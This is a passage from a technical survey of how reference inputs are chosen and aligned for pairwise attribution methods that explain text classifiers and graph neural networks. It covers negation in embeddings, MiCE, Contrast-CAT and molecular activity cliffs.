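A search would therefore rank the negation above almost any unrelated text, and sometimes above a good paraphrase. The effect can be greater in long sentences, where one word makes up less of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two sentences of about 45 words that differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

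Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that these comparisons mix up meaning and wording. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a change of one or two words, while paraphrasing it changes most of them. In Frias's test material, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a faithful rewrite only 6%. Frias scored embeddings by the chance that a random pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a random pair with opposite meanings. When reversals were close to the original wording and rewrites were far from it, this chance was exactly zero in 13 of 18 combinations of embedding and task.

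When the reversals and paraphrases had equally many words in common with the original, the two best embeddings scored between 0.79 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Others did no better than chance. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task, so the confidence interval for the 0.90 score is wide, from 0.73 to 1.00.

The embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but changes in wording can outweigh it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports this for networks that match text with images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across phrases. Without retraining the embedding models, Cao improved how well they recognize negation by giving more weight to the embedding entries that best separate paraphrases from negations.

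An embedding's insensitivity to negation can help or harm pairwise attribution. A developer who wants to know why a review counts as negative can use a positive review with almost the same words, and an embedding will rank such a review highly if the collection contains one. But if the developer wants a reference with the same meaning, to check that a model treats paraphrases alike, the search may return a text with the opposite meaning. One of Frias's pairs, with a similarity of 0.96, consists of an instruction to "withhold the study drug" from certain participants and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold". When the label depends on one word, high similarity is almost no evidence that two texts have the same label.

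The remedy is to run the explained model on each candidate and check its prediction. But a search that requires a different prediction can discard pairs that would reveal a fault in the model. For example, a classifier that ignores "not" gives "the film was good" and "the film was not good" the same score, so the search discards the pair. Where labels exist, it also helps to look at close references whose correct label differs, even if the model's prediction is the same.

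### Which words correspond?

Once we have a reference, we have to match its words to those of the text being explained. We can match the words of "the film was not good" and "the film was good" in two ways.

| Position | Explained text | Reference, by position | Reference, with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the | the |
| 2 | film | film | film |
| 3 | was | was | was |
| 4 | not | good | (gap) |
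| 5 | good | (padding) | good |

If "the film was not good" and the reference "the film was good" are aligned by position, they differ in the fourth and fifth places, but with a gap in the reference they differ only at "not". Suppose a model returns −1 for a text containing "not good", +1 for one that contains "good" without "not", and 0 for one without "good", so the difference to divide is −2. When the texts are aligned by position, the hybrid inputs are "the film was not", which scores 0, and "the film was good good", which scores +1. The fourth place then gets −1.5 and the fifth −0.5, so "good" receives part of the negative attribution even though both texts contain it. With the gap, "not" gets the whole −2.

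The calculation of edit distance also produces this kind of alignment. Let $D(i,j)$ be the smallest number of changes that turn the first $i$ words of the explained text into the first $j$ words of the reference. Then

$$D(i,j) = \min\bigl\{D(i-1,j) + 1,\;\; D(i,j-1) + 1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1) + [x_i \ne r_j]\bigr\}$$

The three options are to leave a gap in the reference, to leave a gap in the explained text, or to pair the two words, which adds 1 to the distance if they differ and 0 if they match. Working through all values of $i$ and $j$ gives the total distance, and tracing back the options that gave the smallest distance gives the alignment.

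This method keeps the words in order, so it can't fully match "long but never dull" with "never dull but long". BERTScore can pair tokens that appear in a different order, and it can also pair "film" with "movie". But it may pair several tokens with the same one, and a hybrid needs each word to have at most one counterpart.

One must also decide what, if anything, to put in each gap. For Shapley values, one can leave the word out, which moves all the later words forward by one place. Integrated gradients needs a reference vector at every position, so a mask or padding token has to fill the gap. This means one must again choose a null baseline, though only for the gaps. If the texts differ greatly in length, most of the comparison consists of gaps. A 10-word reference for a 100-word review leaves at least 90, and the attributions then mostly describe the effect of removing words.

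Many words consist of several tokens, which adds another complication. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and "enjoyable" into "enjoy" and "able", one of the hybrids can be "unable", a real word unrelated to either. Attributions for parts of words are also hard to read. In one of Enguehard's examples, "greasiest" is split into several tokens. Ordinary integrated gradients ranked "gr" among the most important tokens in the sentence, while the version that masks one token at a time chose "ea". Treating all the tokens of a word as one feature solves this problem.

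It doesn't solve the problem of phrases. "The plot was not dull" and "the plot was very good" line up word for word, and their hybrids, "the plot was not good" and "the plot was very dull", are grammatical. But both hybrids are negative, while the originals are positive. Suppose the explained text, "the plot was not dull", scores 0.7, the reference 0.9, and the hybrids 0.2 and 0.1. The attributions are then −0.05 for "not" in place of "very" and −0.15 for "dull" in place of "good". Each single swap changes the score by between 0.5 and 0.8, but the attributions are small because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. Treating "not dull" and "very good" as single phrases avoids these hybrids but gives less detail.

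### Editing the explained text

Another way to get a close reference is to change as few words of the explained text as possible. The program that makes the changes can record them, so the alignment is known, and everything it leaves unchanged is a matched feature.

MiCE (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*) makes such edits in two stages. In the first stage, it trains a separate network, the editor, to fill in gaps. It removes 20% to 55% of the tokens from each training text, choosing those to which the explained model is most sensitive, as measured by its gradients. It then gives the editor the remaining text and its label, so that the editor learns which words go with which label.

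In the second stage, MiCE gives the editor the explained text with gaps and the label of the contrasting class. MiCE looks for the smallest share of tokens it can replace, trying four levels up to 55%, with 15 different completions at each. It keeps the three versions to which the explained model gives the highest probability of the new class and edits these again, for up to three rounds, until the prediction changes.

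| Task | Predictions changed | Average share of the text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts: topic | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading comprehension: multiple choice | 91.5% | 33.1% |

When the editor was not given the labels in either stage, the average edit to a film review grew from 17.3% to 36.9%. The edited texts were about as predictable to a separate language network as the originals, which suggests that they read naturally.

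A small edit to a text can reveal which words a classifier relies on. One classifier labelled a film review ending in "7/10" as positive. When MiCE changed the rating to "4/10", the prediction became negative, although the rest of the review was still full of praise. A pairwise attribution between the two versions would assign the entire difference in prediction to the rating. If the reference were a negative review from the collection instead, nearly every word would differ, and the rating would be easy to overlook. Ross and colleagues found that MiCE's other small edits also replaced ratings far more often than the frequency of these tokens would suggest.

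But more than one small edit usually works. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits of 76 film reviews with edits that people had made to reverse the reviews' meaning. MiCE changed 17.9% of the text and people changed 14.9%, yet MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. Either edited version could serve as a reference, but the words given credit would mostly differ.

MiCE also doesn't guarantee that every change is necessary. 17.3% of a 200-word review is about 35 words, and a few of them may account for most of the effect. Shapley values can separate the changes that affected the prediction from the editor's other changes. If every change were necessary, Shapley values would give them equal shares, as Albini and colleagues proved for yes-or-no decisions, and a list of the changes would be enough. The search is also slow, taking about 15 seconds for a typical film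 review.

Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, make smaller edits without training an editor for each task. Their method, Contrastive Attributed Explanations, looks for the text $r$ with the highest value of

$$\max_i |\zeta_i(r) - \zeta_i(x)| \;-\; \beta\, n(r) \;+\; \lambda \max_{j \ne y}\bigl\{f_j(r) - f_y(x)\bigr\} \;+\; \eta\, p(r) \;-\; \nu\, d(x, r)$$

The functions $\zeta_i$ are 42 topic classifiers, for subjects such as medicine or politics, and $n(r)$ is the number of topics whose scores change noticeably. The first two terms favour an edit that clearly changes the score of at least one topic but not many. In the third term, $y$ is the original class, $f_y(x)$ is the explained text's score for that class, and $f_j(r)$ is the edited text's score for another class. The last two terms reward natural-sounding text, measured by a language network's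 probability $p(r)$, and penalise edit distance $d(x,r)$. The other Greek letters are weights that the developer sets.

To find candidates, the method ranks the words by importance, using an attribution technique such as integrated gradients. It then replaces an important word with a mask, or inserts a mask next to it, and uses BERT to predict words that could fill the mask. It can also delete words. It keeps the best candidates according to the formula and repeats the process if one change isn't enough.

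The topics help choose between edits that all change the prediction. A classifier labelled the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" as science and technology. Changing either "technologies" to "jobs" or "time" to "investment" switches the label to business. Chemmengath and colleagues consider the "investment" edit less informative, because the headline already mentions money and is still about technology.

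The next table compares the two methods on the same classifiers. The similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the original and edited texts.

| Task | Text edited, MiCE | Text edited, Contrastive Attributed Explanations | Similarity, MiCE | Similarity, Contrastive Attributed Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 42% | 19% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Yelp reviews | 35% | 11% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
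| Encyclopaedia entries | 28% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Contradiction between sentences | 25% | 7% | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The newer method changed every prediction and needed less than half as many edits. The similarity scores add little evidence, since embedding similarity depends heavily on shared wording and can stay high even when the meaning is reversed. In two user studies with 75 participants in total, people guessed the classifier's label for a headline from an explanation. They did better with the newer method than with MiCE or an older method, though the studies covered only news headlines.

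A small, fluent edit can still exploit a quirk of the classifier, as generated images sometimes do. Replacing "File" with "Salary" in the headline "Kazaa Owner Cheers File-Swapping Decision" made the classifier label it as sports. Developers can use this as evidence of a weakness, but readers learn little from it about how sports news differs from technology news. They can see both headlines, though, and judge whether the change makes sense.

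### Contrast-CAT: contrasting texts without a similarity search

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports that choosing references by their predicted class alone can also work well. The method is unrelated to Contrastive Attributed Explanations, despite the similar name. A training text can be a reference for class $c$ if the model gives it a probability below 0.001 of belonging to $c$. The method stores 30 such texts for each class and doesn't check whether they resemble the text being explained.

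It compares the two texts inside the network. At each layer $\ell$, the network represents the token at position $i$ by a vector, $A_i^\ell$ for the explained text and $R_i^\ell$ for the reference. The attribution of the token is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_i^\ell \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_{ij}^\ell}\,\bigl(A_{ij}^\ell - R_{ij}^\ell\bigr)$$

where $j$ runs over the entries of the vector. The difference in brackets shows how the two texts differ at that position, and the gradient shows how strongly the score for class $c$ depends on each entry. The weight $\alpha_i^\ell$ is the average attention the token receives, a measure of how much the network draws on it when processing the text.

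This method is related to pairwise attribution but doesn't follow all its rules. It takes the gradient only at the explained text, not along a path to the reference, so the attributions don't add up to $f(x) - f(r)$. A matched word can also receive an attribution, because its vectors depend on the surrounding words and so differ between the two texts.

The method compares tokens by position, without aligning the sentences. For example, when it explains the review "It is very slow.", it compares "slow", the fourth token, with "whole" in the reference "It is a whole lot of fun" and with "witty" in a reference that begins "A delightful, witty" (the comma counts as a token). This may work anyway because each token's vector also carries information about the rest of the sentence, so a vector from a positive review may look positive at any position. The experiments don't test this explanation by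 comparing the method with an aligned version.

Each of the 30 references gives its own set of attributions. To score a set, the method removes the tokens one by one, from highest to lowest attribution, and measures the average fall in the probability of class $c$. It then averages only the sets that score at least one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, about five of the 30 sets would pass, and the explanation of "It is very slow." did use five references.

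Han and colleagues evaluated the method by removing between 10% and 90% of the tokens, highest attribution first, and measuring how far the probability fell. A higher score is better here, unlike in the deletion tests for images. They compared contrasting references with randomly chosen ones and with references from the same class as the explained text.

| Reference | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | SST2 | IMDB reviews |
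|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| Random | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.433 | 0.634 |
| Same class | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.124 |

References from the same class did very badly on all four datasets. This fits the result for IG² on a question classifier, where same-class references reversed the sign of the most important word's attribution. Results improved as the requirement for a different outcome became stricter. Allowing references a probability of up to 0.1 for the target class lowered the average score from 0.696 to 0.627.

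The filter makes the comparison with random references harder to interpret. Both the filter and the evaluation remove the highest-ranked tokens first and favor attributions that cause a large fall in probability, so the method selects its attributions with almost the same test that scores them. Without the filter, Contrast-CAT's average over the four datasets drops from 0.696 to 0.556. The best competing method averaged 0.534 without such a filter, so most of Contrast-CAT's lead comes from the filter.

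The description of the random variant doesn't make clear whether it also used the filter. If it didn't, the advantage of contrasting references in the table is too large. With a much looser filter that accepts anything down to one standard deviation below the mean, contrasting references scored 0.493 on SST2, only 0.060 above random ones. On the other datasets, the gap was between 0.04 and 0.08. The advantage of contrasting references is therefore probably real, but it may be far smaller than the 0.22 gap in the SST2 column.

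A test that removes the lowest-ranked tokens first is less vulnerable to this problem, because the filter doesn't directly select for performance on that test. Contrast-CAT scored 0.147 on SST2, where a smaller fall is better, compared with 0.205 for the best competitor. It also came first on the other three datasets.

The choice of contrasting texts seems to matter little. Han and colleagues replaced the stored references with 30 new random texts that met the same condition, and repeated this 30 times. The average score on SST2 was 0.647, with a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.654 for the stored set. But averaging and filtering would hide many differences between individual references, and the test didn't include the nearest contrasting texts, so it doesn't show whether a similar reference would do better than an arbitrary one, especially for a reader who sees only a single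 pair.

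## How is a reference graph chosen?

Each node in a graph can have features. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and a node's features might include the atom's element and charge. A graph neural network turns each node's features into an embedding, then updates it over several rounds by combining it with the embeddings of neighbouring nodes. After five rounds, a node's embedding depends on everything within five steps of it. To predict something about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, the network typically averages or sums the node embeddings and passes the result through a few more layers.

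### Why deleting an edge is not like blacking out a pixel

Deleting one edge can split a graph in two, whereas blacking out one pixel leaves the rest of a photograph unchanged. For example, a molecule with 30 atoms, 32 bonds and three separate six-atom rings has 18 bonds in its rings, and deleting any of the other 14 splits the molecule in two.

Deleting an edge can mislead an attribution method if the resulting graph is unlike those the network was trained on. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) give an example in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*. They trained a network to tell graphs that contain cycles (closed loops of nodes) from graphs that contain cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). To explain why the network detected a clique in one graph, they deleted each edge in turn and measured the change in the prediction. The edge with the largest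 effect was outside the clique. Deleting it cut the graph in two, and the network had seen only connected graphs in training, so the change in its prediction probably had little to do with cliques.

Deleting an edge also affects more than the two nodes it joined. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that graph networks couple structure and features, because each node's embedding mixes in its neighbours' features. In a network with five rounds of updates, deleting one bond can change the embedding of every atom within about five steps of it.

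One way to keep the graph connected is to leave the edges unchanged and set node features to zero. *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna, 2023) does this one atom at a time. But an atom with no element or other properties is as artificial as a missing bond.

Faber and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only graphs like those in the training data. A real reference graph meets this condition, but a hybrid of two real graphs may not. This is again a reason to look for a close reference.

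### Measures of graph similarity

Graph edit distance works like edit distance for text. It is the smallest number of changes that turn one graph into another, where each change adds or deletes a node or an edge, or relabels a node. *Computing Approximate Graph Edit Distance via Optimal Transport* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which turning a graph with three nodes into one with four takes four changes: relabelling a node, adding a node, deleting an edge and adding another edge.

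Counting the changes is quick once we know which nodes correspond, but exact algorithms for finding the best correspondence can take a long time even for two graphs of six nodes. For graphs with $n$ nodes, common approximations take time proportional to $n^3$, and neural networks trained to predict the distance take time proportional to $n^2$ at most.

Graph edit distance also counts every change equally. *GraphCliff* (2025) describes two drug candidates that are identical except that one has a carbonyl group (C=O) where the other has CH₂. Ignoring hydrogen, they differ by one atom and one bond, so their edit distance is 2, but the molecule with the carbonyl group is 31 times less potent.

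The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel is much faster. Every node starts with a label, such as an atom's element. In each round, the node gets a new label that represents its old label and its neighbours' labels. The kernel then compares how often each label occurs in the two graphs. Each round takes time roughly proportional to the number of edges.

This procedure can miss a graph's overall structure. Six identical nodes can form one ring or two separate rings of three, and either way every node has two neighbours. All the nodes share the same label however many rounds we run, so the kernel can't tell the two graphs apart. It also can't distinguish two real molecules, decalin (two six-atom rings that share a bond) and bicyclopentyl (two five-atom rings joined by a bond).

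A developer can also compare two graphs by their node embeddings in the network being explained. The fastest way is to average each graph's embeddings and measure the distance between the averages, but averaging can hide large differences. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and one graph has nodes at 0 and 4 while the other has both nodes at 2. Both averages are 2, so the distance is zero. Optimal transport instead matches nodes between the graphs. Each node has a weight of one half and moves a distance of 2, so the total distance is 2.

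Transport between node embeddings takes account of structure only as far as the embeddings do. The fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares structure directly as well. Vincent-Cuaz, Flamary and colleagues (2022), in *Template based Graph Neural Network with Optimal Transport Distances*, define it as

$$\min_{T} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Bigl( \alpha\,(C_{ij} - C'_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert f_i - f'_k \rVert^2 \Bigr)\, T_{ik}\, T_{jl}$$

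Here $f_i$ and $f'_k$ are the features of node $i$ in the first graph and node $k$ in the second, and $T_{ik}$ is the weight that pairs the two nodes. $C_{ij}$ describes how nodes $i$ and $j$ of the first graph are related, for example by the number of steps between them, and $C'_{kl}$ does the same for the second graph. If $i$ pairs with $k$ and $j$ with $l$, the first term is small when $i$ and $j$ are as far apart as $k$ and $l$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much structure counts compared with features.

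Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues tested whether such distances can tell apart graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure cannot distinguish. Their classifier measured the distance from each graph to one template graph per class. The nodes had no features, so only the structural term affected the distance. The researchers compared this classifier with GIN, a graph network that distinguishes graphs about as well as Weisfeiler–Lehman does.

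| Classifier | Does the graph contain a four-node cycle? (2 classes) | How long are the extra links across a circle? (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Distance to learned templates | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Distance to real training graphs | 0.63 | 1.00 |

GIN did no better than guessing on either task. The last row also matters for choosing references. One real example per class was a poor guide in the first task, where graphs of the same class vary. In the second task, one real example represents a class perfectly, because all its graphs are the same graph with the nodes renumbered.

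The distance is slow to compute, because each step takes time proportional to $n^3$ for two graphs of similar size. The algorithm may also stop at a matching that isn't the best one. Cheng and colleagues add that the distance doesn't penalize unmatched nodes when the graphs differ in size, so they add dummy nodes to the smaller graph. For a large collection, a developer could use a faster measure to find a few dozen candidates and apply optimal transport only to those.

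### Turning a molecule into a table

For molecules, the usual cheap measure is a fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no bits that record which substructures are present. The MACCS fingerprint has 166 bits, for features such as a bond between nitrogen and oxygen. Chemists compare fingerprints with the Tanimoto similarity,

$$\frac{c}{a + b - c}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of bits set to 1 in each molecule and $c$ is the number they share. Suppose two molecules each have 45 bits set and share 40 of them.

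| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tanimoto similarity | 40 / (45 + 45 − 40) | 0.80 |
| Simple matching (share of all bits that agree) | (40 + 116) / 166 | 0.94 |
| Bits that differ | 5 + 5 | 10 |
| Evaluations for exact Shapley values | $2^{10}$ | 1,024 |

Simple matching is higher because it also counts the 116 substructures that neither molecule has, just as two sparse documents agree on all the words that both lack. The 156 matched bits do reduce the computation, because exact Shapley values would take about $10^{50}$ evaluations if those bits differed too.

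Xu and colleagues used MACCS fingerprints for the two molecular datasets in their study of pairwise Shapley values. One model predicted the dielectric constant of polymers, which reflects how well a material stores electrical energy. The other predicted whether a compound stops HIV from replicating, using laboratory results for over 40,000 compounds.

| Dataset | Model | Measure | Result | Published benchmark |
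|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymers | Boosted decision trees | Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.762 | 0.530 |
| HIV drugs | Random forest | AUC (higher is better) | 0.820 | 0.792 |

They describe the models as competitive, although the error for polymers was 44% above the benchmark. For each dataset, they compared one molecule with a similar reference and plotted the attributions beside those from three methods that fill gaps with average, uniformly sampled or marginally sampled values. They report benefits like those for houses, but from only one example per dataset. The tests of signs, matched features and speed all used house data, so the molecular experiments provide little evidence about which reference works best.

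Xu and colleagues also suggest choosing a reference with the same backbone, so that the shared parts cancel out and the attributions go to the side groups. A medicinal chemist might choose a comparison the same way. The plotted examples, however, used the general similarity rule.

A fingerprint mostly records which substructures a graph contains, and omits where they are and how they connect to the rest of the graph. Decane and dodecane, straight chains of 10 and 12 carbon atoms, have the same MACCS fingerprint. A model that receives only the fingerprint must give both the same prediction, so there is no difference in prediction to attribute.

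The bits also depend on one another. Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction* that Shapley-based tools assume independent features, which fingerprints rarely have. Suppose two of the 10 differing bits stand for "contains nitrogen" and "contains a nitrogen–oxygen bond", and only the explained molecule has them. Then a quarter of the 1,024 hybrids (256) have the bond without the nitrogen, a combination found in no molecule's fingerprint.

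Showing the result on a drawing of the molecule also requires mapping the bits back to atoms. Sułek and colleagues did this for the five most important bits, which often covered more than five atoms. For a graph network, they could select the top five atoms directly. A drawing of the explained molecule also can't show bits that only the reference has.

Fingerprints don't necessarily make predictions worse, though. In the same study, which predicted whether compounds act on three proteins involved in breast cancer, a random forest using fingerprints had AUCs of 0.824, 0.918 and 0.807. The graph network, which had only simple atom features, scored 0.713, 0.916 and 0.769.

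### Contrastive GNN Explanation

Faber and colleagues propose a method that compares real graphs without creating any hybrids. It runs the network on the graphs and keeps the final node embeddings. With equal weight on every node, it measures the transport distance from the explained graph to the others and selects the 10 nearest graphs with the same label and the 10 nearest with a different label. It then adjusts the weights $w$ of the explained graph's nodes to minimise

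$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{H \in \text{other class}} d_w(G, H) \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{H \in \text{same class}} d_w(G, H) \;+\; d_w(G, G)$$

Here $d_w(G,H)$ is the transport distance when the nodes of the explained graph $G$ have weights $w$ and those of $H$ have equal weights. The last term discourages unnecessary changes to the weights by measuring the distance between $G$ with weights $w$ and $G$ with equal weights.

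The nodes that end up with *low* weights are the explanation. A node with no counterpart in the other class adds a lot to the transport distance to that class, so reducing its weight lowers the first term. If the node has counterparts in its own class, reducing its weight increases the distance to its own class, which also lowers the total because that distance is subtracted.

Suppose each embedding is again a single number, and the explained graph has two nodes, one in a tree with embedding 0 and one in a cycle with embedding 4. To keep the example short, we use one reference from each class. The reference from the same class has nodes at 0 and 5, and the other reference has both nodes at 0.

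| Weight of the cycle node | Distance to other class | Distance to same class | Distance to equal weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The total is lowest when the cycle node has no weight, so the method picks out that node.

Faber and colleagues built a test with known correct explanations by generating 2,000 random trees and attaching either cycles or cliques to them. A five-layer network learned to tell the two classes apart with 99% accuracy. If a graph has $x$ edges in its cycles or cliques, the score is the share of the explanation's top $x$ edges that belong to them. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, looks for a small set of edges and features that preserves the prediction.

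| Method | Cycles | Cliques | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Deleting each node's edges | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive GNN Explanation | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| The same, with averaged embeddings | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Replacing optimal transport with the distance between averaged embeddings made no difference for cliques, but for cycles the score fell almost to chance. Nodes in a clique have many neighbours and probably get distinctive embeddings that shift the average. Nodes in a cycle have only two neighbours, like many nodes in a tree, so seeing the difference requires matching individual nodes.

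The scores for cycles call for some caution because, with only two classes, a network could reach full accuracy by detecting cliques and labelling everything else as a cycle. A faithful explanation of such a network would not need to highlight the cycle, so the other methods' low scores would not be a failure.

The method also gave sensible results on real molecules. For a network that predicts whether a compound causes mutations, the method highlighted the NO₂ group, a known cause. A few harmless molecules also contain this group. The method's second choice was a nearby carbon atom next to an oxygen, and only the harmful molecules had both this atom and the NO₂ group.

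These node weights summarise 20 comparisons and don't add up to a difference between two predictions, so they are not pairwise attributions. But the first half of the method, which finds the nearest graph of another class by transport between node embeddings, could also supply a single reference.

### Which nodes correspond?

Optimal transport matches the nodes of two graphs only softly, since the weight of a node in one graph can go to several nodes in the other. Cheng and colleagues turn these soft matches into one-to-one matches, in which every node of the smaller graph gets one partner and some nodes of the larger graph get none. They argue that scoring each pair of nodes separately isn't enough, because the best partner for one node depends on how the other nodes are matched.

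The matching determines the list of differences, and each difference can serve as a feature. In the example with four changes, these features give 16 hybrids. Four are impossible because they contain the new edge without the new node at its end. Treating the node and its edge as one feature leaves three features and eight hybrids, all of which are at least valid graphs.

Chemists usually match molecules by their maximum common substructure, the largest part that both contain. The atoms inside it are matched features, and the rest are the differences. Exact algorithms for finding it are slow, and *ACES-GNN* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 1,800 seconds for each pair. It also allowed rings to match only as a whole, which makes more sense chemically but leaves a smaller common part and more atoms to explain.

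If the search fails, *Multi-scale Graph Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) counts every atom as different, which removes the benefit of a close reference. Otherwise, it uses the first match the software returns. A symmetrical molecule may have several equally good matches, and each could assign a difference to a different position.

When two molecules share a core, we can swap whole side groups instead of single atoms. Suppose the molecules differ at two positions, and a model predicts a potency of 8.0 for the explained molecule and 6.0 for the reference. Putting only the explained molecule's first group on the reference gives 7.5, and putting on only its second group gives 6.2. The first group gets an attribution of (1.5 + 1.8)/2 = 1.65 and the second gets (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. A chemist might be able to make both hybrids, which is rarely true of hybrids made by swapping single atoms or bits.

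### Matched molecular pairs and activity cliffs

Drug researchers often make many variants of one molecule, so their data already contain close references. A matched molecular pair is two compounds with the same core that differ at a single site. If we treat the side group at that site as one feature, we can attribute the whole difference in predictions to it without a Shapley calculation.

Some pairs of similar compounds, called activity cliffs, have very different effects. Chemists express potency on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 1 means that one compound works at a tenth of the other's concentration. According to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, replacing a single atom can change potency by a factor of 10, 100 or even 1,000.

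Definitions vary in how similar the molecules must be and how large the difference:

| Source | Similarity | Difference in potency |
|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues | At least half of the structure in common | At least 10 times |
| Chen and colleagues | Above 90% on at least one of three measures | At least 10 times |
| *Interpretation of Ligand-Based Activity Cliff Prediction Models* | Same core, one site different | Usually more than 100 times |

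Chen and colleagues use three measures: the Tanimoto similarity of the whole molecules, the Tanimoto similarity of their cores, and the edit distance between the molecules written as lines of text. *Interpretation of Ligand-Based Activity Cliff Prediction Models* calls a cliff between a matched molecular pair an "MMP-cliff".

The two molecules in an activity cliff are natural contrasting references for each other, because they are similar and their outcomes differ in laboratory measurements. But pairwise attribution explains the difference in *predictions*, which can be far smaller. For the pair with a 31-fold difference in potency, *GraphCliff* explains that an ordinary graph network can give both molecules almost the same embedding, because a change at one site leaves most atoms' surroundings unchanged. The predictions are then almost equal too, which leaves little difference to attribute.

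Models often miss activity cliffs, which are pairs of similar molecules with very different potencies. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 machine-learning methods on 30 biological targets, and all of them predicted poorly on cliffs. A developer should therefore compare the predicted difference in potency with the measured one before reading the attributions. If the model has missed the cliff, the developer can use the pair to find an error but not to learn why one molecule is more potent.

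A compound may also have many cliff partners to choose from. *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes data on six proteins. For one of them, 216 compounds form 11,210 cliff pairs, so each compound has at least 50 partners on average, and each partner can lead to a different explanation.

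### What do the activity-cliff benchmarks measure?

Activity cliffs can be used to test attribution methods because the atoms that differ between the two molecules in a pair are known. Amara and colleagues used a benchmark of 723 proteins and kept the 350 with at least 50 training pairs. They applied each method to the two molecules separately. The score, global direction, is the share of pairs in which the differing atoms have a higher average attribution in the more potent molecule than in the less potent one.

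The best explanations came from a random forest using fingerprints, combined with a method that replaces one atom at a time with a type of atom absent from the data. To improve the graph networks, Amara and colleagues added a training objective that links the difference in potency to the atoms that differ. This raised the score for 60% to 66% of the proteins, depending on the attribution method, but the random forest still scored higher. The new objective also increased the average prediction error from 0.34 to 0.47 on the logarithmic scale.

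Scores were fairly stable until the two molecules shared more than 85% to 90% of their structure, then fell for every method. The closest pairs were therefore the hardest to explain, even though they leave the fewest atoms to consider. Pairs that differed at one site didn't get better scores overall than pairs that differed at several.

Later work also trains networks on cliffs to improve their explanations. Chen and colleagues used 48,707 molecules from 30 datasets, in which 8% to 52% of the compounds were part of a cliff. Explanations improved on 28 of the datasets, and predictions also improved on 18 of those. Shi and colleagues added a penalty that lets the network keep or discard the common core and the differing groups as units. On three related proteins, this raised global direction by 8% to 47%, depending on the attribution method. However, they assigned pairs to the training or test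 set by the first molecule only, so the second molecule of a test pair could also appear in training.

These results don't show how well pairwise attribution would do. If all matched atoms get zero, the attributions of the differing atoms add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, so checking the sign of that total only tests whether the model ranks the two molecules correctly. A pairwise method would pass on every pair the model ranks correctly, however badly it divided the difference among the atoms.

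An alternative score checks the sign of each atom's attribution. Amara and colleagues avoid relying on it because the correct sign depends on the other molecule in the pair. A chlorine atom, for instance, may count as helpful against a weaker molecule and harmful against a stronger one. This dependence is a problem for a method that gives each molecule one fixed explanation, but in pairwise attribution the sign is supposed to depend on the reference.

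The differing atoms also may not always be the right answer. Shi and colleagues warn that a side group can change how the whole molecule folds or how its core binds to the protein, so they call these labels a heuristic rather than causal truth. *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* allows for this by scoring the core and the other substructures separately on 298 activity cliffs among antibiotics.

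| Model | Cliffs explained by different scores for the core | Cliffs explained by a negative score for another substructure |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| Convolutional network | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| Graph network | 68.8% | 79.2% |

In a pairwise explanation, a core that matches exactly gets no attribution. But a side group's attribution includes any change the group causes in how the network processes the core, so it does not measure the effect of the side group alone.

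### Generating a reference graph

When a collection has no close graph with a different outcome, an algorithm can edit the explained graph until the prediction changes. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim as finding the smallest change to the structure or node features that changes the prediction. As with edited text, the algorithm can record its edits, so we know which nodes in the two graphs correspond.

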